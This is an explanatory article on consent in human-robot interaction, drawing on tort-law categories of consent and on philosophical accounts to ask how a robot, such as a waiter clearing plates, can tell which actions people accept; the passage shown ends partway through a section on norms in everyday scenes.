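# Consent in human-robot interaction: how a robot can tell which actions people expect and accept

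## What consent has to do with robots, and why it was little studied

Human-robot interaction (HRI) research studies how people and robots deal with each other in homes, hospitals, factories, restaurants and other shared spaces. Consent is a person's willingness, or expressed permission, that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong them. It matters in HRI whenever a robot does something to a person, to their belongings or in the space around them.

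A robot waiter clearing plates is a useful first example because little is at stake. One customer has finished eating, laid the knife and fork together and leaned back, so taking the plate is good service. At the next table, a customer with the same amount of food left has put down the fork to answer a friend. If the robot makes exactly the same movement there, it takes away a meal that the customer still wants. The difference is in what each customer was willing to have happen, and the robot has to work that out from small signs because customers rarely say when the waiter may take the plate.

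In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) used the example of the waiter and the plate to argue that consent should be its own research area within HRI. They claimed that consent is part of everyday interactions with robots, even when nothing legally or morally serious is at stake, and that HRI researchers had mostly not studied it.

### Conventions, norms and laws

Taking the second customer's plate is wrong because diners expect waiters to leave food that people are still eating. Such an expectation is a norm, which is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context that enough members of a community expect of one another. Joining the back of a queue is a norm because people expect it of strangers, while taking milk in coffee is only a habit. Context is the place, roles, relationships, objects and moment that determine which norms apply. For example,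 once the same half-full plate is by the restaurant's sink, a kitchen robot can empty it without asking anyone.

Sarathy and colleagues sort social rules by what happens to people who break them. A convention is a stable pattern, such as walking on the right, and someone who ignores it faces mild pressure to conform, scoffing, or no reaction. Breaking a norm brings a penalty meant to change the offender's behaviour. For example, a community may shut out a visitor who wears shoes into a Hindu temple. A law is a written rule against conduct that a society regards as harmful to its basic functioning. A robot waiter could break a convention by rolling down the wrong side of the aisle, a norm by taking a plate too early, and a law by carrying off a customer's handbag.

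Lawrence (2023) draws the lines differently in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a thesis on robots that break social norms. It separates laws, which a state enforces, from norms, which peers enforce informally, and counts conventions and etiquette as norms. The three-step scale is probably more useful for someone building a robot, because it gives a rough idea of how bad a mistake would be.

Consent can release someone from a rule at any of these levels. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, on whom Sarathy and colleagues draw, gives the examples of consent turning a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a boxing match. The rule against hitting people stays in force, but the boxers have released each other from it for the length of the match and within its terms.

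### Consent and preference

A preference is what someone likes, while consent changes what others may do to them. Either can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because people mostly consent to what they like. A patient who hates needles can agree to a blood test, and the nurse may then go ahead. Even if a diner would, on the whole, enjoy a clear table, that alone does not give anyone permission to reach across it.

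Unlike a liking, consent is also something a particular person gives to another, for a particular act and length of time, and can take back. If the patient says "stop", her feelings about needles haven't changed, but the nurse no longer has permission.

An experiment can show what most people prefer without establishing that any particular person consents. If nine people in ten like a robot to refill their glass unasked, that is a sensible default for a designer to choose, but the tenth person still hasn't agreed to it. Sarathy and colleagues object for related reasons to treating robots like any other technology, where consent amounts to the user's preferences. They argue that people expect more humanlike behavior from a robot than from a washing machine, and that robots also affect people who don't use them. Instead of "users", they prefer "interactants", a word they take from the legal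 scholar Ryan Calo.

A robot need not ask before everything it does. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner choosing between two random routes over a kitchen floor, which needs nobody's consent. They also point out that a care robot would burden the person it was meant to help if it sought approval for every motor movement. As a first approximation, they suggest that behaviour people dislike will probably need consent or some other justification, but they add that behaviour people like may often need it too.

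### Why researchers passed it over

Sarathy and colleagues do not set out a list of causes for the neglect, but their article contains several, some stated and some implied.

Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) had specialised by behaviour, studying gaze, approach, touch, interruption, politeness or proxemics (the distances people keep from one another). They usually took a theory from the social sciences, turned it into a program for one such behaviour and tested the result on people. Consent does not fit this division because it affects whether a look, an approach or a touch is welcome. It is relevant to all of these subfields, so no single one was responsible for studying it.

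Most experiments also put one person with one robot. A robot waiter deals with its customers, people walking past their tables, cooks and a manager, and the expectations of everyone in the room affect what any one customer will tolerate. Most of this is missing from a laboratory with a single volunteer. Refusal is largely missing too, because somebody who has signed up for a trial of approaching robots has already agreed to let a robot approach. Consent is therefore the same for every participant, and its effect cannot show up in the results. Sarathy and colleagues hint at this when they mention the consent presupposed in past experiments, and they propose repeating some of the more important ones with consent as a variable.

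The researchers asked participants which behaviour they preferred and how likeable the robot was. A prominent set of common HRI metrics from 2006 included trust, engagement, persuasiveness and compliance, but Sarathy and colleagues found that it left out the normative side of a situation. They called for new instruments that measure consent directly.

Researchers tended to label whatever these methods could not handle as "context" and leave it until the technology improved. The word "consent" also brings to mind sexual offences, or the information a patient receives before an operation. In the earlier writing that Sarathy and colleagues cite, authors who used the word were mostly discussing sex robots or the care of people with dementia. It is plausible that these associations kept other researchers away, but this is a guess about their motives.

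### The approach from behind

The main example in the 2019 article comes from research on how a robot should approach a person. Sarathy and colleagues write that people generally prefer a robot to come from the front and do not like it to come from behind. But if a car is about to hit a pedestrian and a robot behind them can push them clear, an approach from behind is acceptable and perhaps even preferred. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that this is because the pedestrian would have agreed if there had been time to ask.

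In *Robotic etiquette* (2007), the study cited for the preference, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues had a robot fetch things for people and approach them from different directions. Most participants disliked a frontal approach when they were seated, even with a table in between, but accepted it more readily when standing in an open area. Most preferred the robot to come from the left or the right, with a slight preference for the right that a designer could ignore if another route was more convenient. Only the finding about approaches from behind matches the 2019 summary. People wanted the robot in view, even if it had to take a less efficient path. *How May I Serve You?*, which combines two trials with seated people, reports the same dislike of the frontal approach. In *Robot etiquette*, however, Karreman, Utama and colleagues sent a robot towards people who were working in pairs, and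 the individual participants liked it to come from the front.

The mistake helps the argument more than it hurts it. If the preferred direction of approach changes when someone stands up or sits down with a partner, a robot that always comes from the front will often be wrong, even when there is no car nearby.

A robot would still need a notion of consent even if it recorded many of the circumstances that affect people's preferences, such as oncoming cars. Such records would help a designer a great deal, but they would not deal with a customer who says "leave that, please" when everything a camera can see, and everything researchers know about the average diner, suggests that the meal is finished. The customer's words change what the robot may do, whatever the data on preferences.

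The rescue is an awkward example for Sarathy and colleagues, because many people would say that preventing a death justifies the push, whether or not the pedestrian would have agreed to it. The plate is a better example because no harm is at stake, so whether the action is acceptable depends almost entirely on whether the customer is willing.

### How complete the neglect was

HRI researchers had already looked at some questions of consent under other names. Sarathy and colleagues point to work on touch, which had raised the question of the terms on which a robot may presume to touch someone, and to work in proxemics on how people compensate when a robot intrudes on their personal space. Some researchers had also considered context. *Initial Design, Implementation and Technical Evaluation* (2017) describes a planner that takes people's situation into account when choosing a robot's distance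 from them, because someone watching television may not want the robot to stop where it otherwise would. Sarathy and Scheutz, who co-wrote the 2019 article, had also worked on the problem with the psychologist Bertram Malle. Their paper with him, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, started from the observation that human norms are specific to their contexts and full of uncertainty.

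Lawrence's thesis gives a rough idea of how the field labelled its own work. From 3,227 search results, Lawrence and a co-reviewer selected 69 studies of social norms in HRI, published between 2006 and 2023, and sorted them into twelve types: navigation, communication, proxemics, group norms, culture, social conduct, behaviour, performance, perception, cheating, cognition and ethics. Consent is not one of the types, but it does appear under navigation, which includes studies of robots that do or do not ask permission to get past a blocked path. Lawrence, Jouaiti and colleagues (2025) published the review in a journal as *The Role of Social Norms in Human-Robot Interaction*.

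The lack of a category for consent is only moderate evidence of neglect. The reviewers searched for words such as "norm", "etiquette" and "convention", and they left out papers without a user study, a rule that would have excluded the 2019 article. The review does show that researchers who ran experiments on norms rarely thought of them as experiments on consent.

The evidence about "context" is stronger. For *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) searched 27,843 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in the field's main conferences and one journal. They found 320 that used the term "social context" or a close variant, and 58 that used it in the title or at least three times in the text. Four of the 58 defined it. One defined it as the positions and velocities of the other agents, and another based its definition on the angle at which two agents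 approach each other. If researchers were treating consent as part of context, they were relying on a concept that hardly any of them had defined.

Thompson and colleagues define context as the attributes of the agents, of their environments and of the associations between them that influence the interaction. This is broader than defining context as whatever determines the norms, since it can include a robot's colour. Their categories have room for local norms, roles, authority, expectations and trust, but there is no category for consent.

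### What "consent" has come to mean

When HRI researchers write about consent, they often mean something narrower than permission for a robot to act. They routinely use the word for the form that participants sign before an experiment, which covers taking part in the research but not what a robot may do elsewhere. Another common meaning is agreement to data collection. In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction*, Lintvedt (2024) finds that the field uses "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and stresses privacy of information, although a robot with a body also intrudes on what Lintvedt calls physical privacy. For example, a robot needs different permissions to record a patient and to turn the patient over.

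Design guidance also tends to treat consent as a matter of privacy. The HRI Value Compass, an online tool that links ethical values to research on robots, covers consent on its *Privacy* page. The definition there includes agreement to an interaction as well as to data collection, but the examples are about being watched: schoolchildren near a robot that is working with a small group, or care home residents in view of a robot's remote camera. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025), a study of robots for university students with disabilities, participants suggested that consent must be reimagined for robots, especially where an interaction starts immediately or involves a community. The study labels this theme "consent and user agreements", and one participant proposal was an alternative way of interacting for people who would rather not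 share personal data.

Some recent work on consent goes beyond data. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) ask whether people can give informed consent to a robot that influences them through their social instincts by smiling and gesturing. One of their examples is a robot that hesitates before removing plates from a restaurant table, so that people have time to react. They treat the hesitation as a display of uncertainty that the robot does not have. The hesitation also gives people a practical chance to refuse, and a solution to the 2019 plate problem needs something similar.

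Haklidir (2026) writes in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* that research still treats consent almost exclusively as a matter between one person and one robot. Haklidir proposes a conceptual framework for robots that pass tasks to each other, but leaves its calibration to later empirical work. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a workspace. By Haklidir's reading, it does not require a robot to verify that the people there have agreed to what it is doing.

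## The kinds of consent a robot could rely on

Designers have to decide what counts as consent before a robot can check whether people agree to its actions. At a restaurant, one customer tells the waiter to take the plate, another pushes it towards the edge of the table, and a third is on the phone and would not mind whether it is taken. Sarathy and colleagues sort such cases using categories from the law of intentional torts.

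A tort is a private wrong for which the victim can claim damages. Intentional torts include battery (harmful or offensive contact), trespass on land, interference with belongings, and false imprisonment (confining someone). Together these cover most of what a robot can do to a person by moving about. Sarathy and colleagues chose tort law over contract law because people seldom negotiate terms before they deal with each other, and over criminal law to avoid questions of guilty intent and punishment.

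Tort law also covers small intrusions. The American Law Institute's *Torts*, which outlines a project to restate American tort law, explains that victims of an intentional tort can often recover at least nominal damages without proving physical or emotional harm. This rule is relevant to robots because a robot's unwelcome hand on someone's shoulder may cause no harm.

Legal consent is an imperfect model for a robot's decisions, because a court judges an act afterward with evidence from both sides, whereas a robot has to decide beforehand from what it has seen and heard. Sarathy and colleagues use the law only as a guide to social life and do not propose giving robots any legal status.

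### Actual consent

A person actually consents to an act if they are willing for it to happen. Simons calls this the gold standard in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, a 2017 draft with nearly the same categories. He adds that the person need not know they are giving up a legal right. A wrestler who wrongly believes he can sue over any ordinary hold has still consented to such holds.

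Consent is express when someone puts it into words and inferred when their conduct shows it. A customer who says "You may take my plate" consents expressly. A woman who holds out her empty glass without speaking gives inferred consent to having it taken. In Sarathy and colleagues' example of inferred consent, the woman also asks someone to take the glass and bring her some water, which makes her consent express by their own definition. Simons gives the example of a patient who comes for her annual check-up, which is strong evidence that she is willing to undergo the usual physical contact.

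To rely on express consent, a robot has to understand speech, including requests that are not phrased as permission. A hotel guest who asks a porter "Can you pick up my bag, please?" is permitting the porter to lift the bag, although the question is literally about ability. The robot also has to work out which act the words cover. Inferred consent is harder because the robot must know what a gesture means from a particular person in a particular place. Someone who holds out a glass to a waiter probably wants it filled, but someone who does so during a toast probably wants to clink glasses.

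### Apparent consent

Sometimes a person is not willing, but the actor reasonably believes that they are. In Sarathy and colleagues' example, a nurse touches a patient to take her blood pressure. The patient has never been to a doctor before and is averse to physical contact, but the nurse has no reasonable way of knowing this. To separate such cases from actual consent, Simons imagines giving the patient a truth serum afterwards. If she says she was willing, she actually consented; otherwise, the nurse can rely only on how things reasonably appeared.

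The nurse is not liable, but in Simons's view she has still wronged the patient. He compares her to someone who uses force against an attacker who turns out to be harmless. A person who acts on an honest belief avoids liability only if the belief is also reasonable. In Simons's example, a man who keeps kissing his date through her repeated protests is liable even though he sincerely thinks she does not mean them.

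Some courts accept only the affected person's words or conduct as grounds for believing that the person consents. According to Simons, most courts that have considered the matter also accept custom and the conduct of other people. Under that rule, a businessman who grabs a colleague's hand to shake it at a meeting commits no battery, even if the colleague hates shaking hands. Once the colleague says so, custom no longer excuses the handshake. A robot nurse would therefore have to know the clinic's customs and remember patients' objections, probably including those a patient made to a different robot.

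It is harder to say what a machine can "reasonably" believe. If a court considered only what the robot's sensors picked up, a robot with poor hearing would have apparent consent more often than one with good hearing, and manufacturers would have a reason to fit cheap microphones. It seems fairer to the patient to ask what an attentive human would have noticed. Simons's account supports this, since he thinks anyone who relies on appearances must take reasonable steps to check them.

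### Presumed consent

In cases of presumed consent, the actor knows that the person has not consented but reasonably believes they would if asked. Sarathy and colleagues' main example is a child who chases a ball into traffic. Someone nearby pushes him out of the way, and the child breaks his arm. They also give the everyday example of a man who taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions.

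The child is an odd example, because the same article says children lack the capacity to consent. Simons's parallel case works better. In it, a man stops in the road to read a text message, and somebody tackles him to save him from a car.

Simons argues that even someone who correctly predicts what a person would say must also be justified in going ahead without an answer, for example because the contact is minor and benefits the person. One of his cases is a camper who lays a sleeping bag over a sleeping companion who is shivering. If a correct prediction were enough, Simons points out, a nurse could treat patients without asking, based on what patients typically accept.

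A robot would need to know that it could not reasonably ask the person, that custom allows the act, and that nothing suggests this person would refuse. These conditions rule out many actions a robot might otherwise take based on predicted preferences, such as refilling the glass of a customer who is there to answer.

### Constructive consent

Under the doctrine of constructive consent, a person who objects to something can still count as having consented to it, because a reasonable person would have agreed. For example, a police officer orders a driver who arrives at the scene of an accident to wait in his car, and refuses to let him turn round and leave because of the safety risks. The driver counts as having consented to wait, even though he demanded to leave. Simons (2017) discusses a draft rule that limited the doctrine to trivial intrusions with much larger social benefits. His example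 is a passenger who squeezes past a man on a crowded bus after the man has shouted that nobody may touch him.

Lawyers were giving up constructive consent at about the time that HRI researchers borrowed it. In 2019, the year of Sarathy and colleagues' article, a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* listed actual, apparent and presumed consent, and a separate rule for emergencies. It advised courts to stop using constructive consent and to name the real reason for excusing the actor, such as necessity or self-defence. The finished volume came out in April 2026 (American Law Institute, *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*, 2026). Simons, who led the drafting, argues in a recent paper that the category "should be jettisoned entirely" (abstract on LexBlog, 2026).

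Robot designers should probably drop it too. The police officer has authority over the driver, not his consent. A robot in the officer's place would have to know that someone with legal power had decided to hold the traffic. If the robot recorded this as consent, nobody reading the log later could tell that the driver had objected.

### Reluctant consent

A taxi driver takes an unusual route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma, and the passenger says nothing. Sarathy and colleagues think the driver could plead apparent consent in court, but that he ought to notice if the passenger looks away from the windows or closes their eyes, and then consider another route.

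Reluctance is a matter of degree, and the law does not treat it as a separate kind of consent. Simons describes a host who invites a bore to dinner out of obligation, hoping the bore will decline. The host has actually consented to the visit, even if he does not enjoy it. It is less clear that the taxi passenger has consented to anything, since the driver never offered a choice of route. Sarathy and colleagues note that the law is unclear on whether the driver had a duty to offer one.

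A robot taxi could not tell from a passenger's closed eyes whether the cause was trauma or tiredness, but it could easily offer another route. To do so, it would need to identify an alternative and treat the passenger's silence as doubtful evidence of consent.

Simons ranks the legal kinds of consent from actual, through apparent and presumed, down to constructive. Reluctant consent has no fixed place on this scale, because some reluctant people are willing, such as a grudging host, while others, such as a silent passenger, may not be. The table places it between actual and apparent consent.

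| Kind | Is the person willing? | Example | What a robot would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | Yes, and says so | "You may take my plate" | What the words mean and which act they cover |
| Actual, inferred | Yes, and shows it | The held-out glass | What the gesture means from this person in this place |
| Reluctant | Barely, or perhaps not | The silent taxi passenger | Signs of discomfort, and whether there is an alternative to offer |
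| Apparent | No, but seems to be | The touch-averse patient | Local custom, and any earlier objection |
| Presumed | Has had no chance to decide | The child pushed from traffic | That it cannot ask, that the act is justified, and that nothing points to a refusal |
| Constructive | No, and objects | The driver held at an accident | That someone with authority has grounds to override the objection |

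### A state of mind or a signal

Simons, like Sarathy and colleagues, treats consent as a state of mind, and words and gestures as only evidence of it. Many philosophers disagree. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) describes two main camps. On the mental-state view, people consent by deciding to waive a right, and telling somebody only reports the decision. On the behavioural view, they must also communicate the decision, or at least try to. A smaller group, including Renée Bolinger, holds that a recognised act of communication is enough, whatever the person is thinking.

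The mental-state and behavioural views lead to different conclusions in one of Simons's cases. At a party, Bob tells his best friend that he would very much like to kiss Aya. Aya, who knows nothing of this, walks up and kisses him on a dare. On the mental-state view, Bob consented because he was willing, so Aya did not commit battery, although she acted badly. On the behavioural view, he did not consent, because he had not told her.

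The main argument for the mental-state view is that consent protects people's power to run their own lives, so their decisions should be enough to change what others may do to them. If others also had to receive and understand the message, a spam filter that blocked it could cancel someone's consent. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) sets out Bolinger's opposing argument. Suppose a surgeon would wrong her patient by operating unless he truly and stably wanted the operation. She could never see whether he did, so she might sensibly refuse, and he would lose the benefit. If a recognised "yes" is enough, she can operate, and the patient bears the risk that he was wrong about his own wishes.

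A robot can observe only behaviour, so on the mental-state view a customer's nod makes it more likely, but never certain, that the robot has permission to take the plate. On Bolinger's view the nod is itself the permission, and the robot only has to recognise it. If the customer was nodding along to music, the robot has made a mistake on either view. If he nodded at the waiter out of habit while still wanting his food, the robot has permission on Bolinger's view but only apparent consent on the mental-state view.

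Renzo's position is between the camps and is probably the most useful for design. He thinks full consent requires the person to have decided and the other party to be responding to signs of that decision. In his main example, a parent watches on a security camera as an estranged son reaches for money in the parent's car, and decides to let him have it. The son has not violated the parent's consent, but he paid no attention to it. Renzo calls such consent defective, meaning it counts but may leave the son with a duty to apologise or explain.

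Renzo also distinguishes reading a sign of someone's decision from predicting that decision. He argues that if a device lit up whenever someone desired something, other people would still have to wait for that person to decide. A device that lit up when the person decided would be enough, even if the person said nothing.

Renzo contrasts this with a case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver, in which a hurricane threatens the porch of a man who is abroad. His neighbour Katya infers that he would let her onto his property to prop up the porch. She may well be right to do it, but Renzo denies that she has the man's consent. She would have drawn the same inference even if the man had decided on a whim to keep everyone out.

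A designer can apply the same check to a robot waiter. Suppose a customer unexpectedly decides to keep a plate of cold chips. A robot that goes by the time since the last bite would take the plate anyway, while one that watches the customer's hands might notice the decision. Renzo would rely on signs like these even if forecasts proved more accurate in the long run, because he thinks respecting people means responding to what they decide. This could lead to more mistakes by a robot that forecasts well but reads gestures badly, though in a restaurant it could usually avoid them by asking.

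The mental-state view leaves room to claim that someone who said no was secretly willing, and a designer should rule that claim out. Simons sees the same problem in the law on sexual conduct. He says that a jurisdiction wanting "no means no" would have to change its definition of actual consent so that a clear refusal defeats it. The same rule makes sense for robots generally, however confident their predictions are.

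### Is consent more than opening a gate?

Most of these arguments assume that consent is valuable because it gives people control over who may touch them or use their things. Healey calls this the Gate Opener Model and thinks it leaves something out. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can put up a protective barrier whenever her husband Ted tries to have sex with her. She has complete control over whether he touches her, and she can also decide whether he would wrong her by doing so. Something is still badly wrong with the marriage, because Ted ignores whether she consents and only the barrier holds him back.

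In Healey's alternative, the Relational Model, consent also makes possible a valuable way of dealing with each other, in which one person lets the other's consent guide what they do and both understand this. If Carla wants to borrow a treasured book from her friend Dan, it matters to their friendship that she asks, even though a good lock would protect the book.

A defender of the Gate Opener Model can reply that Ted is thoughtless or disrespectful, which is a different fault from acting without consent. Healey answers that Ted could correct this fault only by letting Mary's consent guide him, so the rules of consent ought to reflect her interest in his doing so. This answer is fairly convincing for marriages and friendships, his main cases. He accepts that his account may fit arm's-length business dealings less well, although he thinks a patient would also care whether a surgeon she had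 just met was guided by her consent.

The two models suggest different robot designs. If consent only opens a gate, an emergency stop button and a list of forbidden rooms might be enough, because they give people control. By Healey's standard, a care robot that keeps reaching for a resident until she presses the button would be treating her much as Ted treats Mary. A robot probably could not fully meet this standard, because the value Healey describes depends on both parties being able to recognise and respond to reasons.

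One part of his account still applies to robots. He suggests that both parties should be able to observe an act of consent and know that the other can too, as when two drivers see the same traffic light and each knows the other sees it. A robot could stop its hand short of the plate and show that it was waiting for an answer, then show that it had registered the customer's nod. The customer would then know what the robot had taken as permission and could correct any mistake.

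### Emergencies and objections

The case for letting a robot presume consent is clearest in a rescue. A search-and-rescue robot would be useless if it waited for an unconscious man's permission before dragging him out of a burning room. Sarathy and colleagues therefore want robots that can recognise an emergency and break an ordinary norm in time to help.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, set three conditions for acting on consent that a person has not given. The evidence that the person would agree must be overwhelming, there must be no time to ask, and the act must be needed to avert a serious loss, not merely to bring a benefit. The draft emergency rule that Simons reproduces also requires that the danger substantially outweigh the intrusion and that the rescuer have no reason to think the person would have refused.

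The case against presuming consent starts from autonomy. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, wrote that counterfactual consent "is no consent at all". Simons disagrees, at least for torts, but thinks courts should be cautious with it. Sarathy and colleagues worry that presumed and constructive consent weaken personal autonomy, and ask whether designers should limit a robot's presumptions to a few specific behaviours. One good reason to do so is that a faulty presumption in a robot's software could repeat the same mistake in every building where the robot works, whereas a person who presumes wrongly makes it once. Robots also don't get embarrassed about asking, so they have less reason to presume.

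Dworkin's objection matters less in a real emergency, because the danger is the main justification for the rescue. Asking what the unconscious man would have said mainly helps identify the rare case where there is reason to think he would have refused.

Outside emergencies, the best argument for presuming consent is that asking can spoil the experience. Simons would not hold a woman liable for tickling a close friend by surprise, because asking just beforehand would ruin the fun. Sarathy and colleagues wonder whether a robot might similarly presume consent to make an encounter more enjoyable. But Simons also says that the woman could have asked long in advance. A robot's owner could answer such questions during setup, so the robot would have little need to guess.

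An objection rules out presumed consent. The philosopher David Enoch argues that some refusals deserve more weight than others when the patient is unconscious. He thinks it is much less troubling to give blood to a patient who would refuse it only from a fear of needles than to a Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds. Simons finds this somewhat persuasive, but he wants the law to protect both refusals equally where there is adequate proof of them. A robot has even more reason to treat them equally, since it would be poorly placed to judge how deep a person's reasons are.

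Some acts are justified despite an objection, such as stopping a man who is about to hit another patient. The justification is the defence of the other patient, and calling it consent hides the man's objection. The argument from convenience is weaker for robots than for people, because a commuter who squeezes past a protesting bus passenger has to get to work, while a delivery robot can usually wait for the next lift.

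### What visitors to the Karlsruhe exhibit wanted

There is a little evidence on which robot interventions the public would accept. *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa et al., 2026) describes an exhibit that researchers from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) set up in a busy public space during a five-day event. Four posters each showed a dilemma with two possible actions. Visitors chose an action and wrote its likely consequences on a Post-it note of the colour assigned to that action. Nobody supervised them, and they could skip any dilemma.

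Two of the dilemmas involved Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. When a child ran into the road, Pepper could stop the child at once or tell the parents. When an elderly woman struggled to find her change at a supermarket checkout, it could help her pay or ask other customers to help. The other two involved NAO, a smaller humanoid. It could separate two fighting schoolchildren or call a teacher, and in a pandemic it could decide which of two patients to treat first or wait for a doctor.

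Visitors left 65 notes but did not use the colours consistently, so the researchers could not count votes and sorted the comments by theme. Many visitors wanted Pepper to stop the child in the road immediately. They were more hesitant about the school fight, where they suggested the robot watch, give a spoken warning or fetch an adult. In the hospital dilemma, several rejected any role for a robot in choosing between lives, some said it should try to save both patients, and a few proposed criteria such as family roles. Mital and colleagues conclude that people's acceptance depends on how dangerous a situation is and how well they think the robot can interpret it.

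That broadly fits the legal distinction between emergencies and other situations, but the evidence is weak because the notes came from one city, the researchers collected no demographic data, and nobody faced a real robot. The exhibit was also not designed to study consent. In the supermarket dilemma, neither option had Pepper ask the elderly woman whether she wanted help.

### Acts that consent cannot excuse

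Even clear and willing consent does not always make an act acceptable. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of two people who agree to use a dangerous weapon during sex. If one of them is hurt, the other may be guilty of a crime in Massachusetts, because consent is no defence there to assault and battery with a dangerous weapon.

Tort law may be more permissive than criminal law. Simons found no case in which an adult who had clearly consented to a risk of death or serious injury won compensation for the injuries. He notes that criminal courts punish two people who agree to fight, but most civil courts do not let either sue the other. He also thinks consent would probably protect an extreme haunted house from liability when its staff slap, bind and submerge paying customers, as long as the customers know what is coming and can end it with a safe word.

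An act can also be wrong despite consent, for reasons unrelated to the person who consented. Renzo gives the example of borrowing a friend's car for an unimportant trip. The friend agrees, so the borrower does not violate the friend's right to the car, but it may still be wrong to leave the friend's family without it for several days.

Sarathy and colleagues ask whether designers should make robots incapable of acts that consent cannot excuse. A kitchen robot, for example, should clearly be unable to stab a guest, even if the guest asks it to for a bet. But a ban on everything that risks serious injury would go too far, because it would also stop a surgical robot from operating on a patient who had agreed.

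## How context changes what is acceptable

The same words and gestures permit different things in different settings, so a robot needs to know more than the kinds of consent to tell what a particular "yes" permits. In one of Sarathy and colleagues' examples, a guest arrives at an expensive restaurant. The host welcomes him, steps close and says "May I?" The guest extends his arms, and the host takes off the guest's coat. The guest has actually consented, although neither of them mentioned a coat.

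A restaurant host can ask to take a guest's coat in two words, and the guest can agree by extending his arms, because the setting makes only one act likely. The guest has just come in from outside, he won't need his coat at the table, and taking coats is part of the host's job. Sarathy and colleagues add that patting the guest down would be acceptable in airport security but not in a restaurant. A security officer could ask with the same two words, and the passenger could agree with the same gesture.

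### Changing one feature at a time

Varying the coat case further helps show which features of the setting matter. The variations in the table are examples, and some readers may judge them differently.

| Feature | Change to the case | Effect on the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The host says "May I?" to a passer-by in the street | The passer-by has no idea what he is asking for |
| Role | Another diner, a stranger, says it | The guest has no reason to hand over his coat, and may suspect theft |
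| Relationship | The guest's wife reaches for the coat | She probably needn't ask at all |
| Object | The host reaches for the guest's walking stick | The extended arms do not cover it, since the guest needs it to get to his table |
| Ownership | The restaurant lent the guest the coat for its cold terrace | The host can ask for it back, and the guest has little ground to refuse |
| Timing | The guest is leaving | The same words are an offer to help him put the coat on |
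| Prior signals | The guest has just said he is cold | The host should leave the coat alone unless the guest clearly offers it |

A designer could not determine whether an action is acceptable by scoring each feature of the context separately and adding up the scores. A stranger in the street may not take someone's coat, but he may tap them on the shoulder to ask for directions, and a paramedic may remove an injured person's coat in the same street. Place matters largely because it indicates which roles and customs to expect.

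Sometimes whether an action is acceptable depends only on the relationship between the people involved. Sarathy and colleagues describe a man in a coffee-shop queue who hugs the woman in front of him from behind, because her outfit, pocketbook and demeanour make him think she is his wife. She is a stranger and objects to being touched. The man understands the setting and the custom but misidentifies the woman, a mistake that a robot with imperfect face recognition could easily make.

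Custom also works less well when only one side knows it. In another example from Sarathy and colleagues, a woman at an expensive restaurant leaves a crumpled napkin by her plate while she goes to the bathroom, and a waiter folds it. She has never been to such a place and finds it strange that he touched her napkin. They suggest that customers in expensive restaurants may give much less direct cues than customers in fast-food restaurants. If so, a robot waiter would have to recognise regulars' subtle cues without mistaking a newcomer's behaviour for the same cues.

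### A library table, a hospital room and a bar

Three more of their cases test the list of features. In the first, two people share a library table that seats two, and one of them pushes several of his textbooks onto the other's side. He needs no consent to move his books until they cross an imaginary line down the middle, where an implicit norm of sharing the space fairly begins to apply.

Neither reader owns the table, and the place, the people and the objects are the same before and after. Ownership therefore has to include temporary claims, such as a reader's claim to half a table. A robot that checked only who owned the table would find no reason to stop. The second reader's claim can lapse if she packs up and goes home, and the first can then spread out. If she leaves her notes on the table, he probably can't.

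The second case is set in a hospital room. Visitors bring a patient cards, flowers and Chinese food, and share the food with him. A cleaner later throws out the food containers and some of the cards. Sarathy and colleagues think that once the patient has allowed the cleaner into the room, the cleaner needs no further consent to clear the dirty containers, but might need it to throw out the cards.

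The patient owns both the empty container and the greeting card, so ownership cannot explain why the cleaner may clear away only the container. An empty container is a used item, and clearing used items is the cleaner's job, so here the role overrides ownership. Visitors brought the card to cheer the patient up, and it still serves that purpose.

Sarathy and colleagues explain the override by saying that the cleaner's role implies the owner's consent. If so, the cleaner has to leave the container when the patient says "leave that, I want the rest later". Hospital hygiene rules may let the cleaner take it anyway, but then the cleaner is relying on the hospital's authority, much as the officer relied on police authority with the driver at the accident.

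They also suggest that it might be entirely inappropriate for the cleaner even to ask about the card, because asking would show that the cleaner thought of it as something to throw away. This is a problem for designers, who might otherwise tell a robot to ask whenever it is unsure. The robot could ask a less pointed question, such as whether the patient would like anything cleared. It could also leave the card where it is, which would do almost no harm.

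In the third case, a customer in a bar finishes most of a drink he has paid for and leaves while the waiter isn't looking. The waiter takes the nearly empty mug. Sarathy and colleagues think this is presumably fine, and that it might be justified even if the customer had only stepped out to smoke or take a call. But if he had left his bag on the seat and gone to the restroom, taking the mug might not be justified, because the bag would show that he meant to come back.

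The mug belongs to the bar either way, and the smoker may want the rest of his drink just as much as the man with the bag. The bag changes only what the waiter can reasonably believe about the customer's wishes. Crossing the line down the library table, by contrast, makes consent necessary in the first place. A robot has to use context both to judge what people want and to recognize when it needs their consent. Better cameras might help a robot that misreads a customer because it overlooks the bag, but they won't help one that doesn't know readers divide a table between them.

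### What people think a place allows

These judgements are the intuitions of three researchers, and other people may disagree about what a setting permits. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, reported two experiments using pictures of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a jogging path, a restaurant and a beach.

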